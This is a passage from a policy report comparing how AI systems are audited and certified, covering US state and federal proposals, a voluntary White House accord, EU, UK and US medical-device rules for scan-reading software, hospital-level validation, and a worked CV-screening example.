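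Independent verification organizations (IVOs) in California could do either assurance or certification. They are designated for their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks, and they must propose benchmarks. A hospital could therefore hire one to test its scan-reading software, though the hospital would still have to set the minimum sensitivity itself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for compulsory testing of the models themselves. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares powerful AI models to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to block the release of any that fail. No US state has enacted this. It would require agreed tests and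 pass marks, whereas an audit against the developer's own framework can be done without them.

### Who pays for the investigation

An auditor that needs to examine a frontier model, or a large number of records, may depend on the developer for more than its fee. In August 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI gave METR free API credits to run models for the investigation, and METR used about $400,000 worth, according to the news item on the California Senate site. The investigators used a model from the same family as some of the agents they were studying.

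For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI redacted parts of what they wrote. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

None of this shows that METR was lenient with OpenAI, and the investigation might not have happened without the credits and access. But OpenAI supplied the premises, the computing and the tool, and could have restricted any of them. Readers have to trust METR's account of the redactions, since only METR and OpenAI know what was redacted.

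The new laws would address only part of this dependence. All three let the company under assessment pay the auditor. An investigator in METR's position could comply with the Illinois Act, which expressly allows the auditor to work on the developer's premises and allows restrictions on what the auditor takes away. California's criteria for IVOs mention operational dependence, so the agency could treat large gifts of computing as either a problem or an ordinary cost of the audit. AB 1405 would at least require a registered auditor to report any important gaps in its access.

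Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any single developer for money. This would help with the fees and perhaps the credits. An evaluator would still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, unless a law gave it a right of access, as the Illinois Act does for documents.

### Virginia's study and the draft in Congress

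Virginia has postponed the choice between these designs. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered the commission, a body of the state legislature, to study whether to create a framework for IVOs at all and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider how large the risks from AI are in Virginia, whether anyone can measure them, what standards and methods exist, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to examine whether the state could license IVOs and which agency might run the licensing.

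The Business Software Alliance wanted roughly this order of work in California. Virginia's legislators also gave their IVOs the clearer purpose of assessing whether AI systems meet standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. That would cover a faulty medical product as well as a catastrophe, but not a hiring tool that simply picks the wrong people.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California committee's summary, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted material, staff and records.

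The draft thus combines two measures that the two states adopted separately: the duty to be audited and the control over auditors. It also goes further than Illinois, because the IVO would both verify compliance and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk reduction were adequate. In the weapons example, the IVO could object to the 1% limit itself, or to a test of only 300 attempts. Adequacy is harder to judge than compliance, so two competent IVOs might well disagree about the same developer.

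The federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general. The public would get periodic reports on the findings as a whole, so a customer might learn less about a particular developer than from Illinois's redacted reports. The centre could suspend an IVO or revoke its licence for breaking the rules, which would be a serious threat if most of the IVO's income came from compulsory audits.

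A discussion draft has no legal force. Trahan has since co-sponsored another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own Act if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent third-party audits.

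### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

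Top tech firms signed an accord agreeing to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls are working, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board will evaluate the reports of the company's internal and external auditors. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

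The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the first deadlines in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
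| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start before the companies are required to have the standards that an audit would normally use as criteria. An auditor could spend January advising on those standards, but it would later be judging its own advice.

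The accord doesn't define independence, so it doesn't settle whether this would be acceptable. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), published in Fortune, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calls the accord's arrangements for outside assessment a "giant loophole". As Fortune notes, Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance that the article discusses, and a rule that only accredited auditors could do this work would bring it business.

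Her objection is still reasonable. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that designed its controls, that earns most of its income from the company, or that has never examined an AI model. AB 1405 would clearly rule out the first of these, but it starts in 2029 and applies only to controls that state law requires. Accreditation would help with competence and conflicts of interest, but not with the choice of what auditors examine, which the accord leaves mostly to the companies.

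The FTC can treat a broken promise to customers as deceptive, so a company that publicly promises an independent audit and doesn't get one could still face legal trouble. But the accord doesn't define independence, which would make it hard to show that a company had broken its promise. Signatories that meet the Illinois thresholds will need an annual audit from 2028 anyway. For them, the accord brings the first audit forward by about a year. That audit has fewer rules about who does it, and the report goes to the company's own board.

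## Medical AI in the EU, the UK and the US

Software that reads medical scans counts as a medical device in the EU, the UK and the US, so it must meet legal requirements before it can be sold. Suppose a company makes software that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays, and a radiologist still reads every image. The company needs a certificate from a notified body to sell the software to hospitals in Munich, and it can probably reuse that certificate in Leeds. It needs clearance from a federal agency to sell to hospitals in Cleveland.

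### The EU certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

A missed lung cancer can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. Official EU guidance also considers how directly the software drives the decision. Its example of class III is software that diagnoses acute stroke from images so that doctors can choose a treatment. Software that points a radiologist to part of an X-ray has less influence, and would more likely be IIb. In either class, the company needs a notified body, which does the following:

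1. It audits the company's quality management system, including how the company designs and tests software and handles complaints.
2. It reviews technical documentation on the intended purpose, the risks, the software tests and the instructions for use.
3. It examines the company's evaluation of the clinical evidence and writes its own report on whether the evidence supports the intended purpose.
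4. It issues a certificate for up to five years and audits the company every year, with the unannounced visits that the EU introduced after the PIP scandal.

For class IIb software, the notified body has to review the file of at least one representative device from each group of similar devices before sale. It samples others while the certificate is valid. So if the company makes four X-ray programs that fall into one group, the one for lungs could go on sale before the notified body has read its file.

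The clinical evidence must show that the marks the software looks for have a recognised link to lung cancer, that the software detects them accurately and reliably, and that its output is clinically useful in the patients it is meant for. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, a study on patients. For class IIb, a study on stored X-rays may be enough if the company can justify it. The notified body usually judges the company's study instead of running the software itself.

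Little of this evidence used to reach hospitals. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. An overlapping team later surveyed 173 products and found peer-reviewed papers for about two-thirds. A product without a paper may have good evidence in its notified body's file, but hospitals can't read that file, and the MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices.

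### The AI Act and medical devices

Because the lung software needs a notified body under the MDR, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. The narrower definition of a "safety component", which the European Parliament summarises, doesn't change this because the company's software is the device, not a component of one.

The company's high-risk duties under the AI Act don't start until 2 August 2028, the date for AI in medical devices according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The notified body will then check compliance as part of its MDR assessment. MatrixOne's *Conformity assessment under the AI Act*, by a consultant to device makers, warns that giving the notified body access to training and test data could be a problem for a company that doesn't own the data. The maker of the lung software, for example, may have got its X-rays from hospitals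 under contracts that forbid sharing them. The device rules, not Annex VII of the AI Act, will determine which later changes the company has to report.

The exemption for models on sale before the deadline will apply here too, so a hospital that buys an X-ray reader in 2029 should ask which rules it was certified under.

Device makers had wanted to avoid the double regime. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, noted that medical technology remained subject to "parallel requirements" under both laws. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed an MDR reform that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee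 has largely kept the proposal. If the reform becomes law before August 2028, some of the AI Act's duties may never apply directly to the lung software.

### Approved bodies and CE marks in Britain

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002 that implemented older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies. Approved bodies assess devices for the UKCA mark, Britain's replacement for the CE mark. The MHRA registers devices and acts on problems after sale, but it doesn't review most devices beforehand.

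An approved body would probably never assess the lung software, because Great Britain also accepts CE marks. More than 90% of the devices registered there have one, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). The company would register the software with the MHRA, appoint a representative in the UK if it had no base there, and monitor the product after sale. The hospital in Leeds would then rely on the assessment the company got for Munich.

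MHRA's *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026) describes this acceptance as a transitional arrangement. On 21 October 2026 the government announced that it would make the acceptance permanent for devices that meet current EU rules, though Parliament still has to approve the change. Of 1,056 responses to the consultation, 608 supported indefinite recognition for all the devices covered, and 335 opposed it. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied were opposed, and the government recorded concerns about how safety would be overseen without a British review.

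A month earlier, the government had tabled an amendment to the Health Bill that appears to move in the opposite direction. It would allow a future scheme in which the MHRA itself licenses devices "rather than relying on third-party conformity assessments" (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the amendment changes nothing for manufacturers yet and that further consultation is likely. The scheme would apply to devices that use the domestic route. If CE recognition becomes permanent, those devices will be a small minority, so the MHRA could replace the approved bodies and still not review most of the medical AI in British hospitals.

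The rules for the domestic route are also changing. In 2025, the MHRA tightened the requirements for monitoring devices after sale, and its *Implementation of the future regulations* says that new pre-market rules will follow in 2026. The draft of these rules, published in May, would strengthen the requirements for medical software, according to Hill (2026). According to Hogan Lovells (2026), it would also allow companies to sell devices without a UKCA mark if they are authorised in the US, Canada or Australia. An American company with no EU certificate might find this the easiest way to sell its device in Leeds.

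The weakest point of the current British system is probably class I, where makers declare their own compliance without an approved body. Software that would need a notified body in the EU can sometimes be class I in Great Britain, because the older rules there have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA had set up a year earlier, found that many AI products are self-declared as class I and that their risks and benefits to patients are therefore poorly understood. It suggested that some of them need more than self-registration, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

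Under MHRA guidance, software that only transcribes or summarises clinical conversations, or drafts letters from them, is not a medical device, so the device rules don't apply to it. A British hospital that bought such a tool would have to rely on the vendor's claims about its error rate unless it ran its own tests.

The Commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. As MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes it, a new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. The lung software might spend a year in a few well-prepared hospitals, which would provide evidence that studies on stored X-rays can't. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public database of safety information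 and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government hasn't yet responded.

England has a further check, separate from device law. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, assessed this kind of software for patients whom GPs had referred for a chest X-ray. It recommended more research before the NHS adopted the software, and said hospitals already using it should continue only under evaluation. Several of the products had CE marks. A device certificate shows that a product met the legal requirements for its intended purpose, but NICE was assessing whether the software would benefit patients and the health service.

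### The AI Airlock

In the AI Airlock, the MHRA works with developers to find where existing device rules fit AI badly. It is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing regulatory questions on real products. Taking part doesn't get a product approved. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications, in the year to March 2026. They included a note-taking tool that might drift into influencing diagnoses, an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, and software that detects genetic eye disease.

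Three of the findings apply directly to the lung software. Controlled tests didn't reproduce real-world performance well enough. Clinicians tended to check an AI system's output less carefully as they got used to it being right, so a radiologist who reads every image may start as a good safeguard but become a poor one by the second year. Statistically significant changes in performance aren't always clinically important, or vice versa. The MHRA based these findings on case studies and expert workshops, some of them simulations, so they are informed observations that don't measure the size of each effect.

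The participants most often asked for clearer guidance, particularly on updates. The MHRA launched a third phase on 6 October 2026, focused on monitoring devices after sale, according to its *AI Airlock*.

### FDA clearance in the US

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the product itself. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker compares its product with one already legally on the market, called the predicate. For the lung software, the predicate might be an older program that marks nodules on chest X-rays.

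1. The company shows that its software has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It compares the technology. If there are differences, they must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.
3. It submits test results to show that the software is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the FDA agrees, it finds the two "substantially equivalent" and clears the software for sale.

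If no suitable predicate exists, the company can ask the FDA to classify a new type of device through a route called De Novo. Later products can then use that device as their predicate.

The evidence a company needs depends on exactly what it says the software is for. If the software only moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list, the company mainly has to show that it does so accurately and quickly. If it marks suspected nodules, the FDA normally expects a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software. The cleared use can be narrow. For qXR-LN, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, it covers suspected nodules of 6 to 30 mm in adults. A hospital would be wrong to expect it to find every kind of lung cancer, even if every figure in the sales material were true.

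Equivalence is a relative standard, so a device can be cleared by matching a mediocre predicate. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of cleared AI devices had a predicate that didn't use AI. The clinical evidence is also uneven. In *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined FDA documents for 903 AI devices. They found reports of clinical performance studies for 56% of the devices, and an explicit statement that there had been none for 24%. Some low-risk products may not need such a study. The FDA publishes a summary for each cleared device, so a hospital can look up what the maker tested.

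In December 2022, Congress created a procedure for later updates. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application each time.

The company might plan to retrain its software twice a year on X-rays from new scanners, and to release an update only if it finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set, with false alarms on no more than 10% of the other images. Extending the software to children or to tuberculosis would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use. The UK is considering similar plans with the same limit, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*.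 The MHRA's first recommendation from the Airlock's second phase was to write guidance on them.

### What the hospital still has to check

None of the three systems establishes how well the software will work on a particular hospital's patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) shows how much performance can differ between hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Zech and colleagues trained a model on images from the first two, then tested it on new images from the same two and on images from Indiana.

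They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

The researchers found a likely explanation. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from NIH, and a model could tell from the image alone which of the two an X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy. It could therefore do well by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia for X-rays from Mount Sinai, but this would not help with X-rays from Indiana. Sorting the combined test images by hospital alone, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.861.

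This was a research model, and makers of commercial products now know about the problem, but it isn't rare. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu et al., 2022) reviewed 86 radiology algorithms and found that 81% did worse on outside data, and 24% did worse by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best-known case in a product already in wide use is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, which hospitals used without FDA clearance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, which is an argument for local checks. Kamran and colleagues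 (2024) later studied more than 77,000 stays and found that the model did much worse if they counted only its predictions from before clinicians had begun to act on their own suspicions, after which an alert is of little use.

Local checks take time. Suppose the hospital in Leeds takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year for GPs, and 100 of the patients have lung cancer. If the software finds 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. At a small hospital where it finds 27 of 30, the interval would be about 73% to 98%. Both hospitals would also wait months to learn about the missed cancers, which only come to light when patients return with symptoms or have another scan.

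The hospital also has to decide whether the software fits its work. If the software wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients in Leeds, it will raise 990 false alarms a year alongside the 90 cancers it detects, so only one flag in twelve is right. That may be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss most of the false alarms at a glance, but not if each one leads to a CT scan. Software that moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue is also of little use to a hospital that already reads them all on the same day.

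An update can change these figures, and some changes are much easier to notice than others.

| Situation in Leeds | Flags per month | Missed cancers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms rise from 10% to 13% | 115 | 10 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 89 | 20 |

The radiologists would probably complain about the extra false alarms within weeks. The fall in sensitivity is more dangerous, but it removes less than one flag a month, so nobody would notice it from the workload. A hospital could detect the fall sooner by keeping a few hundred old X-rays with known diagnoses and testing every new version on them before switching over. This needs the vendor's cooperation, so it makes sense to ask for it before signing the contract. The test wouldn't detect a change in the patients or the scanners.

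Many US hospitals that use AI don't test it on their own data. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals did more checking, so patients at poorer ones were more likely to get software that nobody had tested locally.

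### The assurance laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a network of shared laboratories, run as a public-private partnership, that would test health AI on data from varied groups of patients and publish the results. Hospitals without data scientists could use these results, and vendors could avoid a separate evaluation by every customer.

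Several of the authors led the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that brings together hospitals, universities and technology companies. Two others were senior federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, the government's coordinator for health IT. CHAI set out to certify the laboratories. In 2024 it published a draft framework for certifying them and a model card, which is a short, standard description of an AI product for buyers.

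The first objection was that the laboratories might be run by competitors of the companies whose products they tested. CHAI's founders and members included the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Google, which develop or sell health AI. A start-up might have had to hand its product to a laboratory at a hospital that was building a rival one. Republican members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, wrote to the FDA in 2024 about this conflict of interest. They also feared that large companies would shape the tests to suit themselves and that small firms couldn't afford the fees. CHAI's draft required laboratories to disclose their links to developers, which would help a hospital judge a report but wouldn't do much for a start-up that had only a competitor's laboratory to go to.

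The laboratories could have lowered or raised a small firm's costs. One laboratory report accepted by 200 hospitals would save the firm a great deal of work, but if the hospitals also wanted their own tests, the report would be an added expense. Hospitals have good technical reasons to want their own tests. A laboratory in California can show that the lung software fails on some kinds of patient, but not that it works in Cleveland. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, who co-wrote the laboratory proposal, had also co-written a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine* that argued for recurring local validation in place of external validation.

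The federal government has since withdrawn its support. In 2025 the Trump administration's health department said publicly that CHAI did not speak for it. That December the department proposed to drop a rule that requires suppliers of certified health record systems to give hospitals details of the systems' predictive models, such as how the developer trained and tested them. The FDA did ask for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. But federal law doesn't require hospitals to use an assurance laboratory, and the government-backed nationwide network doesn't exist. CHAI continues as a membership body, and private companies sell some of the testing that the laboratories would have done.

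CHAI's most practical product so far is probably the guidance it published in September 2025 with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. It has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety incidents
- assessment of risk and bias
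- staff training.

The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification scheme. It covers how a hospital manages AI and doesn't include product testing. A small hospital could follow all seven elements and still have only 30 lung cancers a year to test with. Incident reports won't solve this, because they seldom include the cases the software got right. Ten such hospitals that pooled all their results would have 300 cancers. If a product found 90% of them, that would be enough to narrow the range for its detection rate to about 86% to 93%, though the average could hide one hospital where the software did badly.

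## How assurance and notified-body certification differ

The lung software needs both a notified body's certificate and tests on the hospital's own patients. Most other AI products get only one of these checks, or neither.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | What becomes public | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
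| EU notified body, AI Act | Quality system and technical file, with tests if needed | The Act and harmonised standards | Provider, from designated bodies | Provider | Certificate, in an EU database (except for police and immigration systems) | Periodic audits, renewal within 4 or 5 years | No sale |
| EU notified body, medical devices | The same, plus clinical evidence | Device law | Maker, from designated bodies | Maker | Summary of evidence for the riskiest devices | Yearly audits, renewal within 5 years | No sale |
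| FDA clearance | The maker's test results | Equivalence to an older device | Nobody: FDA staff do the review | Maker's fee and taxpayers | Summary for each device | After major changes | No sale |
| UK assurance | Whatever the client agrees | Agreed with the client | Client | Client | Client decides | Client decides | Client decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Published standard | Vendor | Vendor | Certificate | Yearly | No certificate |
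| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and its safeguards | AIUC's standard | Vendor, from AIUC's list | Vendor | Certificate | Quarterly tests, yearly audit | No certificate |
| New York hiring audit | Results by sex and race | Fixed formula, no pass mark | Employer | Employer or vendor | Summary of results | Yearly | Employer can keep using the tool |
| Illinois audit | Developer's compliance | The developer's own framework and the Act | Developer | Developer | Redacted report | Yearly | Possible penalty, but the model stays on sale |
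| FTC enforcement | Advertising and the evidence for it | Substantiation rule | Nobody: FTC staff investigate | Taxpayers | Complaint and order | No routine check | Order, sometimes a payment |

In most of these schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, even where the law requires the check. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls an assessor a "second party" if it has a contract with the company and a "third party" if it doesn't, so it would call most of these assessors second parties. ISO/IEC defines a third party by its independence instead, so a notified body is a third party under ISO/IEC's definition but a second party under the institute's. The institute acknowledges that the line is often blurred in practice. Because the definitions differ, a buyer who sees "third-party" on a report may need to ask who hired the assessor.

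### Legal force, criteria and the power to refuse

A notified body's decision has legal force because EU law makes its certificate a condition of sale. A British assurance report has only the force that contracts give it. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a mortgage model that hasn't been independently audited, but it could also drop that requirement if it were in a hurry, whereas a hospital can't waive EU device law.

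Whether a check is required is also separate from whether failing it has consequences. New York employers must have a tool audited but can keep using it even if the results are terrible. The vendor of an AI agent doesn't need an AIUC-1 certificate, but AIUC won't issue one if it thinks the agent failed the tests.

Notified bodies apply criteria that the client can't change, while an assurance client can usually negotiate what the assessor looks at. Fixed criteria matter most when someone wants to refuse a product. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) points out that a check against a defined standard can lead to specific actions, such as compulsory repairs or a bar on market access. It would be hard to justify banning a product because an open-ended investigation found something worrying that no rule mentioned.

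Open-ended investigations are better at finding problems that no standard covers. The auditor in the British recruitment example found that the model favoured people from one area, which a checklist might well have missed. Some of the 15 professionals and experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT felt that standards often limited their work in this way, but others wanted standards to make the scope of a job clear.

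The EU's criteria also leave room for judgement. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider proposes a level and the notified body decides whether to accept it. Until harmonised standards exist, two notified bodies could reasonably accept different levels for the same stadium system.

The power to refuse matters partly because a client can hide a bad assurance report. Suppose a mediocre product has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. A vendor that commissions three separate tests and publishes only the best result has about a 49% chance of getting a pass. This is much harder with notified bodies, because they must tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

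CDT published eight conditions for effective third-party assessment in September 2026. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote them, said that month that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She mentioned measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix what the assessor finds, and a clear division of responsibilities. The EU system includes a version of each, though the standards are late. In a voluntary market the client has to arrange them, and it has little reason to let outsiders learn of its failures.

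### Is certification the technical one?

Assurance can consist entirely of technical testing, although people sometimes describe it as non-technical governance work and certification as technical testing. Some of the best-known outside checks on AI products were made up only of tests. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from two companies that the earlier study hadn't covered misclassified 23% and 31% of these women.

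Commercial assurance can be as technical as notified-body certification. The UK government describes a service from the British Standards Institution (BSI) that assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. BSI also certifies medical devices as a notified body, through its Dutch subsidiary.

Other assurance work combines tests with interviews and documents. The framework by Kim and colleagues includes a chart of who is responsible for what, questions for each of those people, and a scale for rating both the development process and its results. An assessor who used all of it would check much of what a notified body checks.

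Notified bodies spend much of their time on documents and management systems. EU product law has several standard assessment procedures. In a "type examination", the notified body examines a product's technical design, a specimen of the product, or both. In "full quality assurance plus design examination", it assesses the maker's quality system and the design. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, compares these procedures with the one in a near-final text of the AI Act. The report matches the Act's notified-body procedure to the second procedure if the body reviews only documents and the quality system. If the body uses its right to examine the data, the Act's procedure becomes more like a type examination.

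This emphasis on process arises partly because nobody can test software exhaustively. Even a simple program that took 60 yes-or-no facts about a job applicant would have about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. CEN-CENELEC explain that this is why notified bodies expected software makers to have full quality assurance under the old medical device directives. The newer device regulations allow other routes, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no software maker that used them.

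This is a good argument for checking how a company develops its software, but not for skipping the tests. An assessor can estimate an error rate without testing every possible input, and a few hundred well-chosen cases can be enough, as with the refund agent. A notified body that reads the provider's test report and never runs the product has done less technical work than BSI's testers or AIUC's.

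The two still differ in the minimum a client can buy. Some firms in the UK's assurance market sell training and advice, so a company can pay for "assurance" without anybody looking at its model. When a provider applies to a notified body, people who are required to understand AI systems and data will at least read its test results. The weakest assurance jobs are therefore much less technical than a routine certification, although the most thorough ones are more technical.

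### A CV-screening tool in Paris, London and New York

Suppose a company sells a CV-scoring tool that it says "finds the best candidates". Employers in Paris, London and New York each use it to shortlist 200 of 1,000 applicants, and get the same results. The tool shortlists 104 of 500 men and 96 of 500 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.92. There are no large differences by race. But it shortlists only 20 of the 200 applicants aged 50 or over, compared with 180 of the 800 younger ones. The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.44, and a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance.

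| City | Check the law requires | Who does it | Would it find the age gap? | Would it test the claim about the best candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Internal control, from 2 December 2027 | The company that makes the tool | Yes, if the company does it well | Partly, because the company must declare an accuracy figure |
| London | None before use | Nobody | Only if a client pays for a check that covers age | Only if a client asks |
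| New York | Yearly bias audit, if the tool "substantially assists" the decision | An independent auditor | No | No |

In Paris, the company will have to examine its own data for bias, including bias that could lead to age discrimination prohibited by EU law. But under Article 43, as reproduced by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, the procedure for hiring tools "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".

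A company that wanted a notified body's certificate for its hiring tool therefore couldn't get one under the AI Act. It could hire the same firm as a private consultant or auditor, but that work would be voluntary assurance. AESIA calls the CE marking a key indicator of conformity, "but not a test", though an employer in Paris who sees it may assume that an outsider has tested the tool. The French authorities can investigate the tool once it is on the market, but voluntary assurance may be the only outside check before an employer starts using it.

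Employers in Paris might also use a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. Under draft guidance described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the chatbot's provider should consistently exclude high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts to avoid the high-risk duties. An employer that ignored the exclusion would probably become the provider in law and have to carry out the internal control itself, which few personnel departments could do.

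In London, discrimination law gives an employer a reason to look for the age gap. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also checks some of these tools. In 2024 it reported on voluntary audits of several makers of recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. But an employer can't assume the regulator has checked the tool the employer is buying.

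Of the three cities, only New York legally requires an outside assessor for this tool. That assessor would give it a good result because the required ratios don't cover age.

The company could cover all three cities with one voluntary audit that included New York's ratios, added age and disability, and tested the claim about the best candidates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026) could help with the choice of criteria. To test the claim, experienced recruiters could read all 1,000 CVs without seeing the scores. At three minutes each, this would take 50 hours. If they judged 250 applicants suitable, and 120 of these were on the tool's shortlist, the figures would be:

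share of the shortlist that is suitable = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

share of suitable applicants found = 120 ÷ 250 = 48%

A random shortlist would contain about 25% suitable applicants, so the tool is clearly useful. But it misses more than half of the people the recruiters would have wanted, which makes the claim that it "finds the best candidates" hard to defend. The test measures agreement with recruiters, who may be biased, and not performance in the job. The test would still give an employer far more information about quality than any of the legally required checks.

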